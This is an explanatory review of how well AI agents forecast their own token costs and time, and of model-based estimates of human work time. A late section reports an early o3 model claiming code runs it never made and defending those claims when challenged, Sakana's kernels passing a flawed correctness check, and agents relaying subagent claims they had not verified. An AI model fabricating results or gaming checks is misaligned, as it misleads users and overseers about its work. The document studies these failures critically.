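The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens, which might have held the estimates down. Bai and colleagues checked this by removing the example. Most models then stopped following the instructions, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still gave estimates. Their underestimates got worse and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had evidently helped these two models. The prompt also told the agents to count in single tokens and not to round, so a forecast with seven exact digits was not evidence of careful calculation.

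Making the forecast also costs money, because the agent has to read files to produce it. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the job, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%. For the older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the job. If a repair costs $1, a Sonnet 4 customer would pay over $2 for an unreliable estimate. Starting the work without an estimate would cost less and might produce the repair.

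### Forecasts updated during the work

Bai and colleagues also found that when one agent tried the same problem several times, the attempts that used more tokens involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Using more than a moderate number of tokens did not make success more likely. Repeatedly reopening a file is a sign of trouble that only appears once the agent is working, so an agent could predict its token use better halfway through a task than in advance.

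Lin and colleagues tested these predictions in June 2026 with BAGEN. They recorded every step of an agent doing a task. Then they replayed the record to the same model up to a given step, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to answer with a range or with "impossible", meaning that the task could no longer succeed within the budget. They repeated this for each step except the last, but used only a sample of steps for long coding jobs. They asked after the task was over because forecasting also uses tokens, which would have been mixed with those used for the task.

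The test covered GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that may take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, software repairs with a limit of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated 24-week supply business with limits on money, time and storage space

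BAGEN counts only the new tokens at each step, which leaves out the rereading that makes up most of a real bill. That should make its forecasts easier than those in Bai and colleagues' test.

For runs that succeeded, Lin and colleagues scored each answer by comparing the range with R, the amount the agent really went on to use:

score = hit × max(0, 1 − (upper end − lower end)/R).

Here, "hit" is 1 if the range contains R and 0 if it doesn't. An answer of "impossible" scores 0, since the run did succeed. If the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens, some possible answers would score as follows:

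| Answer | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 700 to 1,300 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 500 to 2,000 | Yes | 0 |
| 600 to 990 | No | 0 |
| Impossible | – | 0 |

This score penalizes wide ranges more than the Winkler score used for FermiEval does. If an agent thinks it may need anywhere from half to twice its best guess and states that range, it scores at most 0.25, and it scores zero if its best guess is exactly right. A range that narrowly misses the actual token count also gets no credit. The score has no coverage target, such as 90%, so a low hit rate doesn't mean that an agent fell short of a coverage level it was supposed to meet.

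Even so, the ranges often missed the actual figure. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2's ranges contained it 44% of the time and Qwen's 6.5%. Solving more problems did not guarantee better predictions. Opus solved the most (72%), but its ranges contained the actual figure only 30% of the time.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, predicted ranges that missed the actual value were more often too low than too high. Fifteen of these combinations involved token forecasts, and the other five were in Warehouse, where the models forecast money, time and storage. The bias toward low forecasts persisted from the first part of a run to the last.

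Later forecasts were not reliably better than early ones. Lin and colleagues compared the accuracy of models' success predictions across all steps with their accuracy at the first step alone. Gemini's predictions on Sokoban were much more accurate across all steps, while Qwen's on SWE-bench were less accurate.

The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

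### Stopping a run that will probably fail

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model output "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
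| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by an estimated 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The table shows false alarms as a share of individual answers, and the model has many chances to raise one during a long run.

The savings look surprisingly large, given that most warnings come in the last fifth of a run. One possible reason is that the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have given a different answer a step later. The mix of tasks may also contribute, since savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero on Search-R1, where runs were short. In Warehouse, the researchers set half of the targets out of reach, and they note that this is a feature of the test, not a prediction about real businesses.

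A customer's whole bill would also fall by less than these percentages. For example, if failed runs account for 40% of all tokens, saving half of those tokens cuts the bill by 20%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of asking. In the ten-step example, asking after each of the first nine steps would mean reading the record nine more times, which adds about 225,000 input tokens and nearly doubles the input. Asking only after steps 3, 6 and 9 would add 84,000, but the warning might come later. Caching would make either option cheaper.

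Lin and colleagues then tried to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to forecast better, using the puzzle game Sokoban. After training on correct examples, the model correctly judged whether it would succeed about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. Its predicted ranges contained the actual figure 10.5% of the time before training, and only 47% of the time after further training with reinforcement learning.

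The 47% that the paper presents as a ceiling applies to one model on one puzzle. The same model scored 57% on Search-R1, 78.5% for costs in Warehouse, and 0% on SWE-bench. Coverage also depended on the width of the ranges in the training examples. With ranges 1,000 tokens wide, it exceeded 90% on Sokoban, but a range that wide isn't much help when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

Models trained to forecast costs on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had reached on the first. An agent trained to forecast the cost of repairing software might therefore need separate training to forecast the cost of research.

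### Forecasting from past runs

TokenCast, which Ouyang and colleagues published in September 2026, forecasts an agent's token costs with a separate statistical program instead of asking the agent. The program, trained on recorded runs, estimates the final total from data about the current run, such as the length of the last request, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. It makes no calls to a language model, and all its forecasts for a typical software repair take about 33 milliseconds of computing time.

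TokenCast takes rereading into account by describing any stretch of a run with three numbers: the number of calls (n), the growth of the record (g), and what the stretch cost beyond n times the length of the record at its start (b). When stretch B follows stretch A, the combined value of b is

b = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A).

The last term is the number of tokens the agent uses in B to reread what it added in A. In the ten-step example, the first five steps use 82,500 tokens and the last five use 157,500, although the agent does the same amount of new work in each half. The difference is 75,000 tokens because each of the last five calls rereads the 15,000 tokens that the agent added to the record in the first half.

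Because rereading makes token use build up, a simple projection comes out too low. Doubling the count after five steps gives 165,000 tokens, but the actual total is 240,000. For money in BAGEN's Warehouse, where spending doesn't build up this way, projecting the average so far was often about as accurate as asking the agent.

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of six models on 240 tasks, and tested TokenCast on tasks it had not been trained on. They compared it with three methods for predicting the length of a model's answer and with the agents' own forecasts. On average, TokenCast's error was 14.5% smaller than the best competing method's in each case.

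That average includes forecasts made before a run started, when TokenCast's error was 2.2% larger than the best competitor's, and forecasts made after completed calls, when it was 27.8% smaller. A customer deciding whether to start a job would therefore gain nothing, on average, by using TokenCast instead of the best competitor.

The results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench include an even simpler method, always guessing the median of past runs. The table gives the average error in tokens. GPT-5.4's median run used about 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other.

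| Method | Total, before the run | Remainder, after completed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Agent's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

When the agent inspected the project before the run, its token forecasts were only 15% better than the median. Once the work was under way, its forecasts of the remaining tokens were only 3% better. A company that keeps its old bills can therefore get most of this accuracy for free by using their median, as long as the new jobs resemble the old ones.

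TokenCast had a clearer advantage in predicting ranges. Before the run, the agents' own 90% ranges contained the actual total 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast's. After completed calls, the figures were 77.0% and 91.2%. TokenCast's ranges had an advantage because the researchers widened them using errors on separate tasks, a method similar to the conformal correction in FermiEval, but did not correct the agents' ranges this way. TokenCast's early ranges were also about twice as wide as the agents', averaging 752,500 tokens, so they would be of limited use for setting a tight budget.

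In a replay of 288 recorded repair attempts, stopping runs based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit that let the same number of runs finish. But a run can finish without a working repair. GPT-5.4 solved only about four in ten of these tasks, and the replay did not measure whether the runs TokenCast let finish were the successful ones.

The program also needs examples of the kind of task it is forecasting. On kinds of task that were new to it, its errors after completed calls were 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'. A company whose agents do the same sort of work every week can easily collect 20 examples, but a company with a single unusual project has none.

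### Estimating a project from a formula

Companies may need a budget before any agent has started, and often before anyone has listed the tasks. *ACEM*, published in August 2026, offers a formula for that situation. It adds the infrastructure costs described earlier to the cost of human review and the cost of tokens, which it calculates for each task as

token cost = (input × input price + output × output price) × revision factor × context factor.

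The revision factor accounts for rejected work. If reviewers or automatic checks reject 45% of an agent's results and each rejection leads to 1.8 further attempts, the factor is 1 + 0.45 × 1.8 = 1.81. The context factor accounts for the growing record. For task i out of N, it is 1 + α × i/N, where each organisation has to measure α for itself.

*ACEM* leaves this and its other constants as symbols, and its author has not yet tested the formula on real projects. Its two worked examples use assumed figures. In the first, a simple addition to a web form costs $0.38 in tokens and $6.51 in review. The paper gives the total as $6.93, although these amounts add up to $6.89. In the second, a complex feature costs $35.48 in tokens out of a total of $152.98. Both examples leave out infrastructure costs.

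In the second example, output makes up 21% of the tokens before corrections, but Ouyang and colleagues measured about 1% for GPT-5.4 on software repairs. If the corrected total stayed at 9.6 million tokens but only 1% were output, the token cost would fall from $35.48 to about $20, even without caching. The formula also applies the context factor to output, although a longer record doesn't by itself make an agent write more.

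The context factor, α, may also be too small. The second example sets it at 0.5, so the last task needs at most 1.5 times its basic number of tokens. In the ten-step example, however, the agent reads 3.7 times as much in the last step as in the first. An organisation could choose a larger α, but it would first have to measure some runs, and those runs would also give it past bills to base estimates on.

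*ACEM* is more useful as a list of what a budget should include. An agent's forecast of its own tokens leaves out the reviewer's time, which is most of the cost in both examples. If the token cost in the first example turned out to be double the forecast, the total would rise by less than 6%. The same error could nearly double the total for an agent that works for days without review.

### Why forecasts are too high for time and too low for tokens

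All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their token use, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents usually overestimate how long they will take. GPT-5 overestimated its time on Garikaparthi's short tasks and underestimated its token use on Bai and colleagues' repair tasks.

An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its time on the same task, because time also depends on speed. Suppose an agent expects to generate 2,000 tokens in 200 seconds, but generates 4,000 in 100 seconds. It has predicted half the tokens and twice the time, so it has overestimated the seconds per token by a factor of four. Input tokens make up most of the bill but add comparatively little time, because a model processes input much faster than it generates output. A user who has learned to halve an agent's time estimates therefore has no reason to halve its cost estimates.

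None of these studies tested why the errors go in opposite directions, so the explanations are conjecture. Garikaparthi suggests that models may base their time estimates on how long the work takes people. They may have no comparable figure to raise their token estimates, because until recently people had little reason to record how many tokens a job used.

An agent may also assume that everything will work the first time. Its forecast would then leave out failed tests, wrong turns and repeated edits, as people's plans often do. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that expensive runs contain more repeated work, but they did not ask the agents how many steps they expected to take. The same assumption should also make time forecasts too short, so where agents overestimate time, a stronger error must outweigh it, such as underestimating their own speed.

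Agents may also underestimate because they don't account for rereading the record. An agent that counted each part of the record once would forecast 40,000 tokens for the ten-step job instead of 240,000. This could explain why input forecasts were further off than output forecasts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Bai and colleagues' study underestimated output too, and the models in BAGEN underestimated even though that test counted only new tokens.

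Lin and colleagues attribute the bias to overconfidence, partly because they found that weaker models were more optimistic. Their results fit this only loosely, since Gemini was among the most optimistic models and Sonnet among the least, but both solved 68.8% of SWE-bench problems.

The choice of tasks could also explain part of the difference, because compression makes estimates too high for small jobs and too low for large ones. Garikaparthi's tasks took seconds, while Bai and colleagues' repairs used up to millions of tokens. However, the models in BAGEN gave estimates that were too low even for small puzzles, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that time forecasts were too long across tasks of very different lengths, with little compression.

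A direct test would be to ask an agent, before it starts a job, how many steps it will take, how many tokens it will read and write, and how many seconds it will need. Comparing each answer with the harness's log would show whether the agent had misjudged the amount of work, how much text it would reread, or its own speed.

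## Estimates of how long work takes people

AgentTime asked models how long tasks would take a person, but it had no measured human times to check the answers against. In Anthropic's November 2025 study of productivity, Claude estimated how long people's work would take without AI. Part of the study tested such estimates on 1,000 tickets (written requests for a repair or a change) from open-source software projects. The records included a developer's estimate and the time the work took.

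| Source of the estimates | Log correlation with actual time | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers'. The rank correlations support this conclusion, but the log correlations show a larger gap. Squaring the log correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of working time, and Claude's for 21%.

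The developers scored much higher on log correlation than on rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the tickets, so they were probably better at spotting the unusually long and short ones. The long tickets matter most when planning a schedule.

Including ten other tickets with their actual times in the prompt (third row) brought no clear benefit. It raised the log correlation by 0.02, which could easily be chance with 1,000 tickets, and lowered the rank correlation by 0.05.

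Claude also had much less information than the developers did. Its prompt contained only the ticket's title and description, with an instruction to answer with a number of hours and no explanation. The developers knew the code and the background to the request, and had seen how long similar tickets took. A "login times out" ticket might need one changed setting or a week of rebuilding, and a developer may already know which. The test therefore doesn't show how Claude would compare with a developer who had the same information.

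Two other things could have affected the scores. Some developers may have logged their estimates as the time they spent, which would raise their correlation. Claude may have seen some of the tickets in training, since open-source projects publish them. Anyone can run a similar test with public data, such as the Apache, JBoss and Spring tasks that Alhamed and Storer (2022) collected in *JOSSE*. All of the tasks have a record of actual effort, and 19% also have an expert's estimate.

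Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old. It did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, so newer models may do better still.

### One short ticket and one long one

Claude's estimates were also much more compressed than the developers', and more often too high than too low. Two invented tickets show what compression does to a plan:

| Ticket | Actual hours | Estimated hours | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
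| Correct a menu label | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Replace the payment system | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

The second ticket took 80 times as long as the first, but its estimate was only five times as long. For ten tickets like the first, the estimates total 20 hours and the work takes 5. Adding the payment system brings the estimates to 30 hours and the work to 45. The assistant overestimated the first list and underestimated the second, so no single correction factor would fix both.

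Some compression is reasonable when a forecaster knows little. If Claude can't tell from the descriptions which of two tickets will take longer, a middling estimate for both is a better guess than two extreme ones. More information about the code would help it distinguish them.

### From 100,000 conversations to economic growth

Anthropic used estimates like these to calculate how much AI might add to the US economy. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and estimated, for each one, how many hours a competent professional would need for the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the work would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and using Claude saved about 80% of the time.

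The next step turns the savings into a gain for the whole economy:

total gain = sum over all tasks of (share of US wages) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI).

A task's share of wages is its occupation's share of the national wage bill times the fraction of working time that people in the occupation spend on the task. Claude also estimated these fractions, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as zero gain.

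An 80% time saving means work goes five times as fast, and ln(5) is 1.61. Anthropic spread the total gain over ten years and got 1.8% a year, or about 0.18 in all. Tasks making up only 11% of paid working time would produce that total if AI made them all five times as fast, since 0.11 × 1.61 is about 0.18.

Few of the inputs have been through a test:

| Input | Where it came from | Check |
|---|---|---|
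| Time without AI | Claude's estimate from the conversation | Ticket test; different prompt wordings |
| Time with AI | Claude's estimate from the conversation | None reported |
| Fraction of working time on each task | Claude's estimate from a list of tasks | None reported |
| Wages and employment | US government survey | Official statistics |
| Adoption across the whole economy within ten years | Assumption | Not possible yet |

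Even the ticket test is indirect evidence for the first row, because Claude estimated each software job from a short description and gave only a number. In the main study, it read a whole conversation and reasoned before answering, and the work included law, teaching and menu planning.

Anthropic tested different prompt wordings on 1,800 conversations. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a worker "competent in the relevant field". The correlations between versions, on a log scale, were 0.89 to 0.93. The answers were therefore consistent, but they would be just as consistent if the model doubled every duration.

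The correlations in the ticket test can't reveal such an error either. If Claude's estimates of the time needed without AI were all double the true times, an 80% saving would really be 60%, and if all the tasks had that saving, the 1.8% would fall to about 1.0%. The same would happen if users had spent twice as long on the work as Claude estimated.

Users may well have spent longer than Claude estimated, because it can't see what they do after a conversation ends. For example, Claude estimated that people completed curriculum work in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, a 96% saving. If a teacher then spent another hour correcting the result, the saving would be 74%. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than Anthropic's 80%. The company lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as cases where AI made work slower, and suggests that work done outside the conversation or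 the trials' use of older models may explain the difference.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate Claude's estimates for the conversations, and presents the 1.8% figure as an exercise, not a prediction. In a later account of the research, Anthropic writes that its earlier work validated the estimates of time both with and without AI. However, the ticket test covered only the time without AI.

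### What happened to the 1.8%

In January 2026, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, the interface through which companies connect their own software to Claude. They also tried other assumptions:

| Assumption | Added productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
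|---|---|
| As in November | 1.8 |
| Savings reduced by the rate at which Claude succeeds | 1.2 (Claude.ai) or 1.0 (API) |
| Work that AI doesn't speed up holds back the rest | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both of these | 0.8 (Claude.ai) or 0.6 (API) |
| Workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| As in November, but counting much rarer tasks | About 5 |

The 1.8 in the first row doesn't independently confirm the November figure. With ten times as many conversations, the researchers had to decide how often a task must appear before its time saving counts. They chose a minimum of 200 conversations because it reproduced the November figure. A minimum of 15 gave the 5 in the last row.

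The success rates, 67% for Claude.ai and 49% for the API, are Claude's own judgements. Appel and colleagues compared such judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. They tested mainly for "directional accuracy", or whether higher scores usually go with higher true values. That is enough for comparing types of work, but multiplying a time saving by 67% works only if 67% is about right.

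The average estimate of how long a task would take without AI also rose, from 1.4 hours in November to 3.1 in January. The November study took the median for each type of task first, which reduces the influence of very long jobs, so the rise may not reflect much change in how people used Claude.

Anthropic says in its *economic index june 2026 report* (2026) that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. It began surveying users in April 2026, but asking people about their work does not directly measure how long that work takes.

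### Estimates made from finished work

A model can estimate human time more easily after the work is done. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had run. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions in each session but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output.

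METR compared 34 of these estimates with human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one judged eight more from the resulting code changes and tickets. The log correlation was 0.83. Most of the model's estimates were longer than the human ones, and they were typically within a factor of two or three of them.

METR measured the time people spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a user typed at least one message, rather than by asking a model. This makes its figure for that time more reliable than Anthropic's. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI gave speed-ups of about 1.5 to 13 times for the seven people. Several of them also estimated their own speed-up over a few days, and every answer was below the model-based figure.

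METR treats the speed-ups as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In the eight cases judged from code changes and tickets, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Another reason is that the sessions leave out the rest of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

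Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a similar system to show customers how much engineering time Devin saves them. For *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), 126 users estimated how long the work in 258 completed sessions would have taken without Devin. Cognition used 25 of the sessions to develop its system and 233 to test it. The system's estimates had a log correlation of 0.74 with the users' estimates, and about half were within a factor of two of them.

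These scores look much better than the 0.46 in the ticket test, but they measure different things:

| | Anthropic | METR | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | A ticket's title and description | A summary of the finished session and its code changes | The full record of the finished session |
| What its estimates were compared with | Logged working time | People's estimates | Users' estimates |
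| Cases | 1,000 | 34 | 233 |
| Log correlation | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Seeing the finished work makes it much easier to estimate how long it took, but someone planning a project doesn't have that advantage. Cognition found that the number of changed lines of code, with no AI involved, accounted for 27% of the variation in its users' estimates. That corresponds to a log correlation of about 0.52, which is higher than Claude's score on the tickets.

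A model's agreement with people's estimates is also weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with measured times, because the model and the people can make the same mistake. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%. A model that agreed with those developers would have been wrong about whether the tools saved time.

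The log correlation also depends on how much the tasks vary in length. Suppose a model's estimates are within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If two-thirds of the tasks are also within a factor of two of the median length, the correlation will be about 0.71. If two-thirds are within a factor of four instead, the same errors give 0.89. METR's correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 34 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the 95% range would run from about 0.68 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for Cognition.

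### Cognition's correction

Cognition's first estimates were consistently too low, by a factor of about two, while METR's model usually gave longer times than people did. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Cognition told its estimator to count only work that the user had not already specified, and to assume an engineer with the right expertise. Cognition then corrected the estimates with the formula

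corrected hours = 2.28 × (model's hours)^0.923,

which turns an estimate of 2 hours into 4.3. The company describes the remaining errors as roughly unbiased, but it doesn't mention a separate set of sessions for fitting the formula. If it used the 233 test sessions, the fit itself removed the bias there, and new sessions might still show one.

Cognition also argues that individual errors cancel when a customer adds up many sessions, but in its own results they didn't cancel fully, and the users' estimates added up to 1.4 times the corrected total. The company explains that if the estimate is 2 hours and the true time is equally likely to be 1 hour or 4, the estimate is as likely to be double the true time as half of it, but the average true time is 2.5 hours. Adding more sessions would reduce the random variation in the total but wouldn't close this gap.

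Cognition did not correct the gap and calls its total deliberately conservative. The total is conservative compared with what users reported, but users may have overestimated the time Devin saved. Some gave their figures in interviews with Cognition, which could have encouraged generous answers, and the company benefits when Devin's work looks valuable. Cognition published these weaknesses and also noted that an hour saved on a cancelled project has little value.

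### Inferring human time from models' successes

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate human time without asking a model for it. They look at which AI models succeed at a task, on the assumption that tasks that defeat most models also take people longer. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

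where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Liu and colleagues converted difficulty into time using 170 tasks with known human times. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of those times, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. If a task takes a person 30 minutes, a task one unit harder should take about 68 minutes, and a task two units harder about 153 minutes.

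They then compared both these inferred times and direct estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with human figures for two other sets of tasks. For the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the human figures were broad categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The inferred times matched these categories much better than the direct estimates, which were compressed and hardly separated the longer categories, even though the prompts included reference points for tasks of different difficulty. Compression is therefore not limited to Claude or to Anthropic's prompt.

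The second set, Cybench, consists of security puzzles from competitions and records how long the first solver took on each. Both models got the order of the puzzles broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. The fastest competitor is likely to be quicker than an ordinary expert, which could explain some of the overestimate. Of the times inferred with BRIDGE, 92.3% were between half and twice the recorded time, though Liu and colleagues left out puzzles that no model had solved.

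BRIDGE helps researchers estimate how long a benchmark's tasks would take people. It is not much use for estimating a new ticket, because it needs results from many models that have already tried the task. One of those attempts might already have fixed the problem.

### Whole projects

Research on planning software work often uses story points instead of hours. Developers assign these numbers to show how much effort a task needs compared with others. They often do this in a session called planning poker, where they discuss each task until they agree. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) studies such estimates in 16 software projects, and *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) examines whether giving a model similar past tasks improves the estimates.

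A model can match a team's story points without accurately predicting how long the work will take. Eight points may mean a day for one team and a week for another. The team also assigns points before it does the work, so if it misjudges a task, a model that gives the same number is wrong too.

There is even less evidence on estimates for larger plans. *LLM-Augmented Flow for Project Conformation and Task Complexity Evaluation* (Sysoev, Semenov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score the complexity of tasks in a real financial-technology project. Nobody had recorded how much effort those tasks took, so the researchers present the scores as their method's output, not as validated estimates. No 2026 study appears to have compared an assistant's estimates for a range of whole projects with the effort those projects took.

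Suitable data on software estimates are scarce. According to Shape of Code's *repo of software estimation datasets* (2025), overestimates are common in the available records of whole projects, but the records are too few to establish other patterns reliably. Many of the estimates probably came from companies competing for a contract, which had a reason to bid low. Others are based on the number of lines of code in the finished system, which has to be guessed when the estimate is made.

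Adding up ticket estimates doesn't solve the problem, because a project's early list of tickets is rarely complete. If a team lists 100 hours of work and later finds another 60, perfect estimates for the listed tickets would still give a project ratio of 0.63.

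## Measurements reported but never made

Someone who doubts an assistant's forecast can ask it to run a short test instead, but this helps only if the assistant actually runs it. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that reported calculations it had never run.

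### Invented runs in OpenAI's o3

The version that Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but it still told users that it had run Python programs. In one conversation, it falsely claimed that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and had copied the numbers into its answer.

Transluce's researchers found some of these cases in their own conversations with o3 and others by having another AI model play the user and try to provoke false claims. They then used software to search the transcripts for patterns. Transluce describes the fabrications as frequent, and found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did. Because many of the conversations were designed to provoke such claims, they don't show how often an ordinary user would have encountered one.

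When users challenged o3, it often defended its false claim to have run code. In one conversation, it gave a user a large number that it said it had generated with a program and tested to confirm it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. The user asked for the original number, and o3 said it had closed the program and lost the number. Asking an assistant whether it ran a test may therefore produce a second fabrication.

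Transluce suggested several causes but did not test them. Some apply to language models in general, such as a tendency to invent facts and to go along with what the user seems to assume. Others concern reasoning models. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't do something, and a model trained with a code tool may act as if it still has one. OpenAI also removed the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so if a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, that reasoning was no longer available and o3 could only produce a plausible story. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed graders that, during training, had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

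### Wrongly measured speed-ups at Sakana AI

A figure can also come from a real measurement and still be wrong. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a GPU. The company reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median of 1.52 times, and claimed far larger speedups for a few operations, up to 381 times.

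Outsiders soon tried the published kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of them and found the results were bogus. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found an error in the code and said Sakana should have been suspicious when it ran its benchmark twice and got very different results.

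A fault in the test let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the required calculation. Sakana apologised, tightened the test and promised a revised paper, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. They describe speed-ups of 50 to 120 times on the flawed tasks as fake. They also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs, and there the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard version.

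The 1.49 is an average from a new run and February's 1.52 is a median from the old one, so the 1.49 is not a corrected version of the 1.52. A few fake results can raise an average a lot while hardly moving a median. If nine of ten kernels are 1.5 times as fast and the other appears to be 50 times as fast, the average is 6.35 and the median is still 1.5.

Different evidence exposes each of these errors. A log of o3's commands would have been empty, showing that the model had invented its results. Sakana's system did run and time its kernels, so a log would have seemed to support the speed-ups. To find the fault, somebody had to check what the kernels calculated. Similarly, if the assistant that reported 40 seconds for 100 training steps ran them but a bug skipped most of the data, its log would look normal, but the figure would be useless for predicting how long the full job would take.

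### Agreement between agents

Asking a second agent to confirm a figure helps only if that agent makes its own measurement. In the AI Village exchange, three agents ended up agreeing on "80+ minutes". The second agent could have read a clock in the 25 seconds it had, but the start and end times give 74 minutes, so none of the three measured the duration correctly.

Averaging independent measurements reduces error because their errors partly cancel. If three agents each make a separate measurement with a typical error of 6 minutes, the average has a typical error of about 3.5 minutes (6 divided by the square root of 3). If two of the agents copy the first agent's figure, the typical error remains 6 minutes. The copied figures also agree exactly, so a reader may find them more convincing than three real measurements that differ slightly.

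An error of 6 minutes in 74 rarely matters, but an invented test result can spread in the same way. Many agents now hand parts of a job to subagents, other agents that report back to them. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Why grading can reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing answers partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

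Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the rule in advance. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but that penalty would make guessing worthwhile above a two-thirds chance.)

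| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.6 |

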